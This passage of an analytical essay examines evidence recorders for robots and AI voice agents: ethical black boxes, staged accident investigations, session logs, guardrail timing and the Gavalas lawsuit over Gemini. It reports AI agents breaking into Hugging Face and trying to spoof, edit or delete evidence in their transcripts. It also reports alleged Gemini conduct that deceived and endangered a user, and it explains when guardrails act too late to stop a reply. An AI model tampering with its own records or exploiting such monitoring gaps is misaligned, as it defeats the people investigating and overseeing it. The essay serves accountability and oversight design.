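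Under a similar arrangement for the EBB, a robot could send a 32-byte hash to an independent body every hour. This would total less than a kilobyte a day, and the hashes would reveal nothing about the home. The body would need to keep them for as long as the recorder kept its data, because the recorder erases the start of its own chain as it overwrites old records.

The recorder's independence matters as well as the mathematics. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the airline neither builds it nor controls who opens it after an accident. The paper proposes adding a hardware component, not made by the operator, that would confirm what software was writing the log.

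None of these methods can show that a record was true when the machine wrote it. Brömme (2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*) warns that a compromised system could record and seal a harmless substitute for what really happened. His proposal followed an incident that year in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators documented the agents' attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. A recorder may therefore need protection from the machine it records as well as from the people who own it.

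Tamper-evidence would also have done little about Cruise, whose video was genuine but whose staff did not tell regulators what it contained.

### What a neural network can give as a reason

In a robot that follows written rules, the reason field can hold the actual cause of an action. The draft's example is "obstacle detected". The program turned the robot because a sensor reading was over a limit. If the programmer saves the result of that check, the investigator knows which rule produced the turn.

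A neural network calculates an action from its inputs using a very large number of learned values, and no single step need correspond to a reason a person would recognise. A developer could have another program label each action, or have a language model write a sentence about it, but the sentence might be convincing and wrong. For example, a care robot might knock over a walking frame and log "clearing a path to the door". That explanation would be wrong if the robot would have done the same with no door in view.

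An investigator could test this by running the same network on the original images and then on copies with the door edited out. For a neural network, the inputs are therefore better evidence than a written reason. The inputs also help with omissions, such as a robot failing to notice that somebody has fallen, because a log of decisions has no entry for one the robot never made.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use replay in this way to divide responsibility among machines and people who send one another commands. Each sender signs its commands and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, the system removes a suspected command, runs the events again and checks whether the harm still happens. The replay is exact only if the investigators have the same model, software that gives the same output every time, and a simulated environment that starts in the same state. Otherwise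 they must repeat the run many times and estimate how much the command raised the risk. The method cannot detect influences outside the recorded messages, such as a person moving an obstacle.

The EBB draft would not support this kind of replay. One image every 10 seconds is too few to reconstruct what a network received, and the draft has no field specifically for the version of the network that was running. Even if the manufacturer stored the version number in the meta data, the recorder keeps only one meta data record, so an update after the accident could replace it. The recorder could store images more often for short periods. At ten a second in the draft's format, 32 GB would last 87 minutes, which would cover many accidents if something then locked the memory to prevent overwriting.

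Winfield and Jirotka's group also wants people to be able to ask a robot, "Why did you just do that?" and have it answer from its own recorder. The group concedes in a footnote to the draft that this breaks the one-way rule, because the control system would have to read the recorder. A fault in the recorder could then affect the robot. It would be safer for a separate program to read a copy of the log and answer on the user's phone.

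The answer would be no more reliable than the data behind it. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, accept that nobody should treat a robot's account of itself as neutral. They see the black box as useful only within an investigation by people, who would compare its data with testimony from witnesses and experts.

### The exoskeleton accident

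Winfield and Jirotka's research project, RoboTIPS, has tested such investigations by staging accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third staged accident, which volunteers acted out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. It involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things, made by the company Tribonix.

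Students played Paul, a warehouse worker who wore the exoskeleton; his supervisor, Mike; a second supervisor; a senior manager; and a paramedic. One of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's expert. They improvised their lines, and only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot beforehand. Two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue and then scuffle. Mike falls, hurts his back, and accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denies it, then ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he says afterwards that the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself.

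The EBB received 12 data points from the exoskeleton once a second and stored them on a laptop. Four came from sensors that measure electrical activity in the biceps and triceps of both arms. Two were the decision signals that switched on the elbow motors, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault prevented the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors.

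The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone and then read the log. They soon realised there had been two accidents.

| Accident | What the log showed | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffle | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms | Paul might not have pushed Mike | Low |
| Falling box | All readings dropped to zero | Exoskeleton lost power | High |

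The investigators had low confidence about the scuffle because the muscle data were missing. Even complete data might not have settled the matter. The recorder took one reading a second and measured movement only at the elbows, so it could have missed a quick shove or a push from the shoulders.

The finding of a power loss was right, because the organisers had deliberately disconnected the power. But the log was weaker evidence for it than the paper suggests. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", yet also reports that a record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. The missing muscle data had already shown that the recording could go wrong. The witnesses' accounts made a power failure much more likely, since Paul said the device had stopped responding and the paramedic could not move his arm.

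For safety, the organisers cut the power while Paul was not moving a box. But the investigators concluded that the power had failed while he was lifting one, so they presumably got the timing from his testimony.

The researchers recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry that shows the robot is on and working. This would help investigators recognise a faulty sensor, but if the heartbeat stopped, they would still have to work out whether the robot had lost power or the wireless link had failed. A recorder inside the robot with its own small battery, or with capacitors like an EDR's, could record a drop in the main supply.

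The investigators made four recommendations:

- Keep co-workers a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- Make it mandatory to obey a senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor.
- Build in a fail-safe so that a power failure cannot freeze the exoskeleton under load.
- Add an alarm that warns the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

The log contributed most to the third recommendation. Interviews alone would probably have been enough for the first two. The fourth addresses the unplanned fault, although it is unclear whether the sensors failed or only the recording of their data did.

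Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they also had trouble understanding the log's data from the muscle sensors and control system. They asked for a tool that could plot trends or replay the movements. In retrospect, they would have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive while covering only part of what happened.

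The scuffle raises the question of who should have the data. The 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues follows aviation in separating safety investigations from blame. Whether Paul pushed Mike is largely a question of blame, and an employer could use the same log to discipline Paul. The draft standard does not specify who may read the recorder or for what purpose. Workers who expect their employer to use the data against them have a reason to interfere with the recorder or avoid wearing the device.

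### The care robot and the toy dog

The first exercise was based on a fictional case in the 2020 framework. An elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard and falls. Her robot fails to call for help, and a paramedic later finds it wandering aimlessly. The recorder's data for the previous 24 hours show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. They also show errors in its sensor data, which the investigators attribute to a cleaner wiping the robot with disinfectant.

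The framework uses why-because analysis to find the causes. The investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause Rose's fall but failed to raise the alarm. Her alarm bracelet would not have helped, even if she had remembered to wear it, because it relied on the same hub. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably did not understand the request. The framework therefore recommends adding a backup connection through the mobile phone network and sending such alerts to a maintenance engineer.

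This illustrates well how a record could lead to a repair, but it is not a test, because the researchers invented the accident, the data and the solution. The example also depends on a long record, and an EBB with 1 GB of memory that saved images as the draft suggests would have kept less than five of those 24 hours.

RoboTIPS later staged a similar accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes an April 2022 pilot in which colleagues from the Bristol laboratory played the witnesses and two Oxford researchers investigated. The full exercise followed in July with different investigators. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that both teams correctly deduced the robot's role.

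The second exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl who became addicted to playing with her robot dog. One of several causes was a software virus that had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the organisers staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used testimony and the recorder's data to find out why the dog had misbehaved. A recorder that saved data only after a collision would have been useless here. A simple checksum might also have been inadequate, because a virus that can change a robot's behaviour may also be able to change its log.

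Staged accidents have an advantage over real ones because the organisers know the true cause and can check the findings against it. But the investigators always had both the log and the witnesses. RoboTIPS has not reported giving the same accident to a second team without the log, so nobody can tell how often investigators would have reached the right answer without it. The project could make this comparison fairly quickly, since the exoskeleton accident and its investigation took only one day.

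The investigators were not fully independent either. According to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024), Carl Macrae led the investigation in all three main exercises. Macrae is an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, so the process was probably realistic. But he had also co-written the 2020 framework, including the fictional case on which the first exercise was based. The project's members designed the accidents, supplied the recorders and reported whether the investigators had succeeded. Three successes under these conditions are decent evidence that people can use an EBB in an investigation, but weak evidence about how well it would work when a manufacturer disputes the findings or when nobody planned the cause.

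### Who investigates when a robot hurts someone

When Winfield's group published its framework, social robots had no equivalent of an air accident agency. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive would have to be told about accidents with robots in workplaces and schools, and the Care Quality Commission regulates care homes in England. The researchers doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. After an accident in a private home, they thought the victim might have no option but to contact the manufacturer.

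Workplaces are better covered. In June 2016, a robotic machine at a car-parts factory in Alabama killed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker. The assembly line had stopped, and she had entered the robot's station to clear a sensor fault when the machine restarted. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigated and announced 23 violations (Claims Journal, *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman*, 2016). The case then went before an administrative law judge (OSHRC, *Decision and Order*). OSHA could investigate and cite the employer without an EBB because it had the authority to inspect the factory and impose penalties. A family whose care robot had failed would have neither power, even if the robot contained a perfect record.

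Nobody has a reliable count of robot injuries, even at work. Winfield's group searched OSHA's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. The US research agency NIOSH found that 61 people died in robot-related incidents between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many deaths over a shorter period. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that the United States has no standard codes for robot-related injuries and that its injury data lack detail on how the injuries happened.

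Failures of surgical robots are much better documented because the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, collects reports of them. A study cited in the 2020 framework found 10,624 reports between 2000 and 2013, covering 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, in more than 1.75 million procedures. Investigators can use such reports to identify failures common enough to deserve attention, but the reports cannot replace a recorder.

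Researchers who study humanoid robots have had to find other sources. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) analysed 126 events in which people and humanoids worked near each other. Half came from online videos, and the rest from published research and industrial demonstrations. Videos can show what a robot did, but they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because companies and bystanders choose which ones to post.

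A case in Macau shows how a minor public incident may be handled. In March 2026, a woman using her phone on an evening walk noticed a humanoid robot behind her. The robot did not touch her, but the shock left her feeling unwell and she needed hospital treatment, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. Police identified the operator as a man in his fifties, who said he was testing the robot and planned to use it to promote his business. They reminded him to stay vigilant and said they had not seized the robot. The woman did not press charges.

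A reminder was probably a proportionate response to the harm. But the police did not explain in their statement why the robot came so close, and there is no sign that anyone examined its data. An EBB could have shown whether the robot's sensors had detected the woman and whether the operator or the software had controlled its approach. If the software was responsible, other robots of the same model might do the same, and a reminder to one operator would not prevent it.

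### Whether manufacturers want the recorder

No manufacturer is publicly known to sell a robot with a recorder that follows the EBB draft. Tribonix cooperated in the research by lending the project its exoskeleton and helping with the exercise. RoboTIPS has presented the draft to robotics experts and policymakers at a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford.

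Eight years after the original proposal, *Embodied AI* (2025) still recommended that future standards require robots to carry black boxes. It suggested recording sensor data and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. It also warned that the recorders would give hackers another source of private data. Saving only those minutes would reduce this risk compared with keeping everything until memory fills up, but the recorder would need a trigger that recognised psychological as well as physical harm.

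Developers already have good reasons to record what their robots do. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists analysis after a run among the abilities its developers want. They would like to log all data, ideally without loss, because failures can happen too fast for a busy operator to follow. Such a log would be far more detailed than the EBB draft requires.

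The main obstacle to adoption is therefore probably liability rather than the cost of recording. A private log helps a developer repair its robots, but an EBB would also help injured people prove their claims, and under Shavell's formula that can leave the developer worse off.

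## Voice-agent session logs, and the lawsuit over Gemini Live

A voice agent produces much of its own record as it works, whereas robot makers would have to add an ethical black box to their machines. The agent's software turns speech into text and makes tool calls, which are requests to run other software, such as a program that issues refunds. The stored record of one conversation, called a session log, can hold audio, transcripts, tool calls and timestamps. The log is good evidence of what the agent did in other computer systems, but often weaker evidence of what the caller said and heard.

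### From the caller's last word to the agent's reply

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, describes how one turn of a conversation worked in the company's toolkit in April 2026:

1. Software listens for speech and decides when the caller has finished.
2. The model starts to produce its reply as audio, with a transcript alongside.
3. A guardrail, an automatic check that can cut off the reply, reads the transcript after every 100 characters and again when it is complete.
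4. The caller hears the audio, which usually takes longer to play than the transcript takes to produce.
5. If the caller speaks over the agent, the toolkit stops the reply and cuts its copy of the audio back to what the caller heard.

The waits in this process are already long by human standards. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the most common gap between human speakers, across ten languages, is no more than 0.2 seconds. The researchers work for a freight company in Monterrey that wants an agent to phone truckers and negotiate rates. They played the same recorded lines to three systems and timed the replies from the listener's side. The median wait was 2.6 seconds for Pipecat, 3.1 for LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live, a newer OpenAI model. Some of the delay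 came from detecting when the trucker had finished speaking. In 31 per cent of LiveKit's replies, the software predicted that the trucker had more to say and waited 2.5 seconds instead of its usual 0.6.

Prior approval of every sentence would more than double the wait, because a hundred characters is about 17 words, which takes a person about four seconds to read. But unlike Uber's car in Tempe, a voice agent won't hit anyone if it pauses. How long it can pause depends on callers' patience, and callers will wait for some things. For example, a pharmacy's agent could say that it was checking and stay silent while a pharmacist read its answer about a dose.

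### How much a caller hears before the guardrail acts

An agent speaking 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including spaces, says 15 characters a second, so 100 characters take 6.7 seconds. They would take 8.3 seconds at 120 words a minute and 5.6 seconds at 180.

The guardrail can usually act sooner, because the model writes faster than it speaks. Suppose the model writes g characters of transcript a second and the check takes c seconds. The check of the first 100 characters then finishes after 100/g + c seconds. At a speaking rate of 15 characters a second, the caller has heard 15 × (100/g + c) characters by then. The table assumes that playback starts when the model begins to write and that the check takes half a second. The model writes 60 characters a second except in the last row, where it writes no faster than it speaks.

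| Reply and guardrail setting | Check starts | Result arrives | Characters already heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-character reply, checked when complete | 0.7 s | 1.2 s | 17 |
| Long reply, checked every 100 characters | 1.7 s | 2.2 s | 32 |
| Long reply, checked every 500 characters | 8.3 s | 8.8 s | 132 |
| 900-character reply, checked only when complete | 15 s | 15.5 s | 232 |
| Long reply, checked every 100 characters, slow transcript | 6.7 s | 7.2 s | 107 |

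With the default setting and a fast model, the caller hears only the opening of the reply before it is checked. The second check finishes after 3.8 seconds, when the caller has heard 57 characters, so the agent has not yet spoken any of the additional text that this check covers. With a slow transcript, the caller hears nearly everything before the guardrail can flag it.

Short answers are the hardest to stop, and a plain "Yes" would finish playing before the check was complete. If the 40-character reply is "Yes, you can take both tablets together.", the caller hears "Yes, you can take" before the audio stops, and may well treat that as the answer.

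The speed of the check also depends on what it looks for. The example in OpenAI's guide searches the transcript for one forbidden name, which takes almost no time, but such a search could not tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. A second language model might, but it would take longer, and the caller would hear more before it finished. Developers can also turn off automatic replies and inspect the caller's words before the model answers. This may keep an agent away from forbidden subjects, but it would not catch a wrong answer to a permitted question.

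### Refunds can wait

Once the caller has heard a sentence, the company can only correct it, but the software can hold back a tool call until someone has reviewed it. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the agent then asks before running it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this pause before cancellations, edits and other actions with side effects. For workflows in general, the developer can save the paused state and resume from it later, when the decision arrives.

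This is prior approval in the strict sense, but developers can weaken it in two ways. They may let one approval cover every later use of the same tool in the session, which makes the approval more like a licence. They may also copy the sample code in both guides unchanged. That code approves each request automatically, presumably as a placeholder, so no person would review the requests.

Callers will notice the wait for approval, though perhaps less than developers fear. Tool calls already added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in the three systems that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested. A supervisor who took 20 seconds to approve a refund would add a much longer delay, but most callers have waited longer than that on hold. For a large refund, the agent could end the call and confirm the decision by message.

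Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) warn in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that an action may still be pending after a voice agent's speech is cut off. For example, a guardrail could silence an agent halfway through promising a refund while the payment still went ahead. Developers may miss this in testing, because only 13 of the 91 evaluations they surveyed checked what had happened in outside systems or which actions the agent had carried out.

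### What the default log leaves out

The toolkit keeps a local history of each session, with the caller's messages, the agent's replies and the tool calls. The history includes audio only if the developer turns that option on. An investigator who has only the default history must rely on transcripts, which have several weaknesses.

OpenAI calls the transcript of the caller's speech a rough guide to what the caller said, not an exact copy of how the model interpreted it. The model responds to the audio, and a separate program produces the text. If a caller says "fifteen", either one might register "fifty" while the other is correct. The text can also arrive after the model has begun to reply.

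An interrupted reply has no final transcript. People tend to interrupt when the agent has misunderstood them or said something alarming, so the missing transcripts tend to be the ones an investigator would most want to read.

Developers can also edit the history. It exists partly to give the model context, so the toolkit lets them correct or remove messages. One example in the guide deletes everything the agent said. Developers cannot edit tool calls in the same way. A company that wants evidence should copy each entry to a separate store as it is made and protect that copy with the hashes and outside witnesses proposed for robot recorders.

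Timestamps can also be wrong. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that LiveKit's figures gave a median wait of 2.4 seconds when the listener had waited 3.1, mainly because they left out the time the audio spent travelling. Pipecat's figures were 9 per cent too low. GPT-Live's timestamps gained 0.8 seconds on the computer's clock over about two minutes. Errors of this size seldom matter, but an agent speaks two words in 0.7 seconds, so a log could show a caller saying "ok" before a price when the caller said it after.

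Storage is not a good reason to leave out the audio. Telephone audio takes 8,000 bytes a second in each direction, so both sides of a ten-minute call take 9.6 MB, and a million such calls take 9.6 TB.

### Calls that a transcript cannot explain

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests whether agents act on sounds that a transcript would miss. The benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same but the audio changes in a way that calls for a different action.

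| Caller's request | Sound in the audio | Action on the words alone | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with disconnecting the power | A medical monitor beeping | Schedule the disconnection | Put it on hold |
| Radio check from a ship | A faint mayday underneath | Carry on with routine traffic | Acknowledge the mayday and impose silence |
| A bet on the home side | A child's voice | Place the bet | Suspend the bet and verify age |
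| Confirming a new prescription | Noise over the drug's name | Confirm it | Ask the caller to repeat it |

When the audio indicated a need for protection, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a pipeline that read only a transcript. In the disconnection call, all four of the leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked what they had heard. Three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold.

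These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary calls, because Mangla designed the scenarios so that the sound would matter. Most of the clips were synthetic, and an AI judge that often disagreed with human listeners had approved most of them. The finding about transcripts matters more for after-the-fact review. The speech recogniser in the words-only pipeline left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. A reviewer reading only that transcript of the disconnection call would see a customer agree to a date and an agent book it, and would have no reason to investigate.

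A guardrail that reads the transcript has the same limitation. When a text-only model was given the transcript and a written description of the caller's voice, it took the correct action in 76 per cent of emotional calls where the scenario did not state the rule, better than any system did from the audio without help. But Mangla wrote those descriptions from the scenarios' specifications. The systems' own descriptions of what they heard often understated the caller's state, so a company could not safely keep the agent's notes and discard the recording.

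Audio alone would not show whether the agent in the disconnection call failed to hear the monitor or heard it and ignored the rule. An investigator could find out by playing the recording to the same version of the model and asking it what was audible, as the benchmark does. The answer affects what needs fixing. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would improve the leading systems' scores by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would add 0.28.

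### An "ok" that became an agreement

People often say "uh-huh" or "ok" to show that they are listening. In the freight study, a program said such words while each agent was speaking. Pipecat and LiveKit stopped talking almost every time and often treated the word as the trucker's answer. An "ok" led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, and none of the 15 GPT-Live calls.

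The counts are too small to rank the systems. If all three were equally prone to the mistake, all five cases would fall in Pipecat and LiveKit by chance about 12 per cent of the time. But five false agreements in 45 calls show that the problem occurs, at least with the default settings and these deliberately awkward callers. Pipecat stopped for any speech its detector confirmed, which could take as little as 0.2 seconds, and LiveKit stopped after half a second of speech, so a single word was enough to stop either.

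In a transcript, the mistake could look like a valid deal, with an offer from the agent, an "ok" from the trucker, then a tool call that registers the agreement. A log like that of OpenAI's toolkit might have no final text for the interrupted offer. A recording with the two voices on separate channels would show that the trucker spoke while the agent was still talking, and perhaps before the agent had stated the price.

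The price in a transcript may also be wrong. Pipecat's transcripts had errors in 6 per cent of all words but 13 per cent of amounts of money, and LiveKit's figures were similar. GPT-Live's transcripts had errors in fewer than 3 per cent of amounts. One person recorded all the lines, in Spanish and without a telephone network, so the rates on real calls could be quite different. Errors in amounts still matter most in a negotiation, and a company that monitored only the overall error rate would miss the higher rate for amounts.

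A better log would help the trucker dispute the deal, but preventing the mistake would be simpler. The agent could repeat the price and wait for a clear acceptance before registering anything. The freight company already negotiates by WhatsApp, so it could also ask the trucker to confirm the amount there.

### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They divide the possible causes of an incident into flaws in how developers built the agent, conditions in which it was working, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted.

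The example of a customer-support agent shows why reviewers need more than a transcript of the conversation. The agent normally looks up a customer's orders, but sometimes a limit on requests blocks the lookup and it gives generic advice instead. A transcript would contain only the poor advice, while the tool's record would show the failed lookup, which the company could fix without changing the model.

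For a voice agent, a useful session log would contain:

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Audio of both sides, on separate channels with one clock | What each person could hear, and who spoke over whom |
| Transcripts, including the unfinished text of interrupted replies | What the guardrail read |
| Tool calls, with approvals and results | What the agent did, and who allowed it |
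| Versions of the model, its instructions and its turn-taking settings | Whether other calls have the same fault |
| Guardrail results and flags, with any response to them | Whether anyone knew, and what they did |

How long to keep a log depends on how long harm takes to come to light. A caller who receives the wrong refund may notice within a month, but a family may need much longer to connect a death with a conversation. Florida and California generally allow two years to sue for a wrongful death. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have none to show an investigator in such a case, even if they would have helped the company.

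Keeping everything for years would put users' privacy at risk, since the recordings include talk of health problems, family quarrels and bank details. A sensible compromise would be to keep the tool calls and settings for as long as a claim is possible and to delete most audio after a few months. A complaint, a flag or an irreversible action would lock the whole session against deletion, much as a car's recorder locks its data when an airbag fires. The company should also keep a random sample of ordinary calls, or reviewers will see only failures that somebody has already noticed.

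### Consent to recording

Recording a call without consent can break the law, even when the purpose is safety. US federal law generally allows recording when one participant agrees, and that participant can be the company. California and Florida require the consent of everyone in a private call. Companies usually announce the recording at the start and treat callers who stay on the line as having agreed.

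A recording announcement does not reach everyone whose voice is important to the log. In some VoxParity scenarios, a second person is telling the caller what to say, and that person may never have heard the announcement. Some callers will also refuse to be recorded. If the company serves them without recording, it will lack logs for people who may differ from other callers, as with police officers who switch off their cameras. If it refuses to serve them, anyone who needs the service has little choice but to consent.

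The penalties can give companies a strong reason to record less. California law lets a person claim $5,000 for each violation, even without proving financial loss. If a voice agent's wrong answers cost 100,000 callers $20 each, the harm would total $2 million. If the company had recorded the same calls unlawfully, the claims could in theory reach $500 million.

Storing text instead of audio may not avoid the problem, because a program still has to process the audio to transcribe it. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer who phoned a Domino's restaurant sued the company whose AI took the call. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in August 2025. The argument was that a supplier that could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its product, could count as an outsider listening in rather than as the restaurant's tool. Under that reasoning, the restaurant's consent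 would not be enough. The supplier would be safer if its contract allowed it to keep logs for investigating incidents but not for training.

A 2026 ruling about Gemini, by contrast, favored Google. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of using Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls, because the plaintiffs had not given enough detail about what data Google had accessed. The judge allowed them to amend it, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The case was not about recording phone calls, and it does not establish that such recording is lawful. It does show a difficulty for people whose activity is logged, since much of the detail they need may be in the company's own records.

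Safety recording is still possible. A clear announcement, a short retention period and a ban on other uses would deal with most of the objections from callers. Background voices are a harder problem, and legislators could help by exempting recordings that a company uses only to investigate incidents.

### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide on 2 October 2025. Joel Gavalas alleges negligence and a defective product. The lawsuit was the first of its kind against Google, though OpenAI had already faced several, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

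According to the complaint, Gavalas first asked the Gemini chatbot for help with shopping and travel. On 12 August he started using Gemini Live, which lets people talk with the chatbot and responds to emotion in their voices, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*. The complaint alleges that Gemini then presented itself as his wife, convinced him that federal agents were watching him, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami airport and finally encouraged him to kill himself. No court is known to have decided whether these allegations are true.

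About two weeks after Jonathan's death, his father searched his computer and found the conversations. They came to 2,000 printed pages, according to Jargon (2026), *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, in the Wall Street Journal. The family had the main record without asking the company for it. In the Key Largo crash, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to recover traces of a deleted file before Tesla found its copy.

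The log contradicts the simpler versions of both sides' accounts. Google says that the conversations were a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that when he asked whether this was role play, Gemini told him it was not. According to the Miami Herald's summary, the complaint also alleges that Gemini offered no help when he wrote that he was afraid to die. Jargon reviewed transcripts in which Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in fiction, and sometimes tried to end the conversation. In the last conversation, it directed him to a hotline a couple of times. But the story resumed after the reminders, and Gemini had urged him on earlier the same day.

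Each of these statements may therefore be accurate about some part of the 2,000 pages. A jury would need to see what came before and after each reminder, because a count of hotline referrals would not show whether Gemini withdrew the advice in its next reply.

The printed pages also cannot show how distressed Gavalas sounded when he spoke to Gemini aloud, as he often did, or in what tone it answered. This matters to the lawsuit because the complaint partly blames design choices that made Gemini more lifelike. If Google kept the audio, it could be better evidence of how they sounded than anything the family found.

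### Whether Gemini's systems raised a flag

Reports of the complaint appear to conflict over whether the user's messages were flagged. Chow (2026) reports in the TIME article *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that, according to the complaint, the user's messages about self-harm and violence generated 38 "sensitive query" flags within Google. The Miami Herald gives the same number and says the flags came within five weeks. But Fortune (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened.

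The complaint alleges that Google's systems raised flags, since TIME and the Miami Herald both give the same specific count from it. There is no contradiction if the flags were internal labels and the sentence about detection means that they led to no protective action. That is an interpretation, and the sentence is worded more strongly than the flags allow. The sentence also fits poorly with the hotline referrals, which suggest that Gemini recognised the danger at least some of the time.

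It is less clear what happened to the flags. The complaint alleges that Google never restricted the account or intervened, but that doesn't establish whether anyone at the company read the conversations. If nobody did, the failure was in how Google routed its flags, whereas if a reviewer read them and did nothing, the problem was that person's judgement or instructions. Google's internal records might show which of these happened, but the family's 2,000 pages cannot.

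In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the claims. It said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that "AI models are not perfect", and that it builds its safeguards with medical and mental-health professionals. Google also described what Gemini told Gavalas, which is a fair point in the company's defence, but did not answer the allegation about the 38 flags.

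As of April 2026, Google had not filed an answer or a motion, and the court had scheduled a first case-management conference for 2 June, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. No later ruling or settlement is publicly known.

Google has changed Gemini since the family sued. Once Gemini offers professional help, the offer now stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Google also said it had trained the model not to reinforce false beliefs. Both changes address failures described in the complaint, but neither would have a person read repeated flags. In November, another lawsuit reached federal court in California. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over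 Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Without the dates of those conversations, the case is not evidence that the new safeguards failed.

### Flags that nobody acts on

A guardrail has a second or two to stop a sentence, but the harm alleged in the Gavalas case developed over seven weeks. If the complaint's count is right, there was about one flag a day. Someone who reviewed each flagged conversation a day late would still have had many chances to intervene in later ones before Gavalas died.

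Only review across many conversations could do this. A check that reads one reply at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss where the conversations are heading. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, told TIME that guardrails seem to get more fragile as conversations get longer. She also noted that Google had made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025. If the chatbot can use what a person said last week, its safety checks should be able to use the same history.

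The main practical objection is volume. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and raises flags on 1 in 1,000 of their accounts each week. Reviewing those 100,000 accounts for five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a week, the full-time work of roughly 210 people. A company of Google's size could afford that, but many of the flags would come from novelists, worried friends and people who had made a single dark joke. The company could start with accounts that had five or more flags in a week. Gavalas's account averaged more than seven a week, according to the complaint.

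Reading private conversations is a serious intrusion, and some people who find a chatbot helpful might stop confiding in it if they knew that staff could look. But a company can respond without a person reading everything. It could end a role play after repeated flags, switch off memory and the emotional voice, or pause the account and offer a human counsellor. A reviewer would need to see only the cases where these steps failed. Companies would have to test these measures, because suddenly removing a chatbot that someone depends on might be dangerous.

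Managers would also need to know which flags were still unanswered. A chatbot company could keep a list with the time of each flag, the response and the person responsible, similar to the weekly list that a camera supplier sent to a trucking company's safety manager. Managers would then see a backlog of unanswered flags before anybody was hurt.

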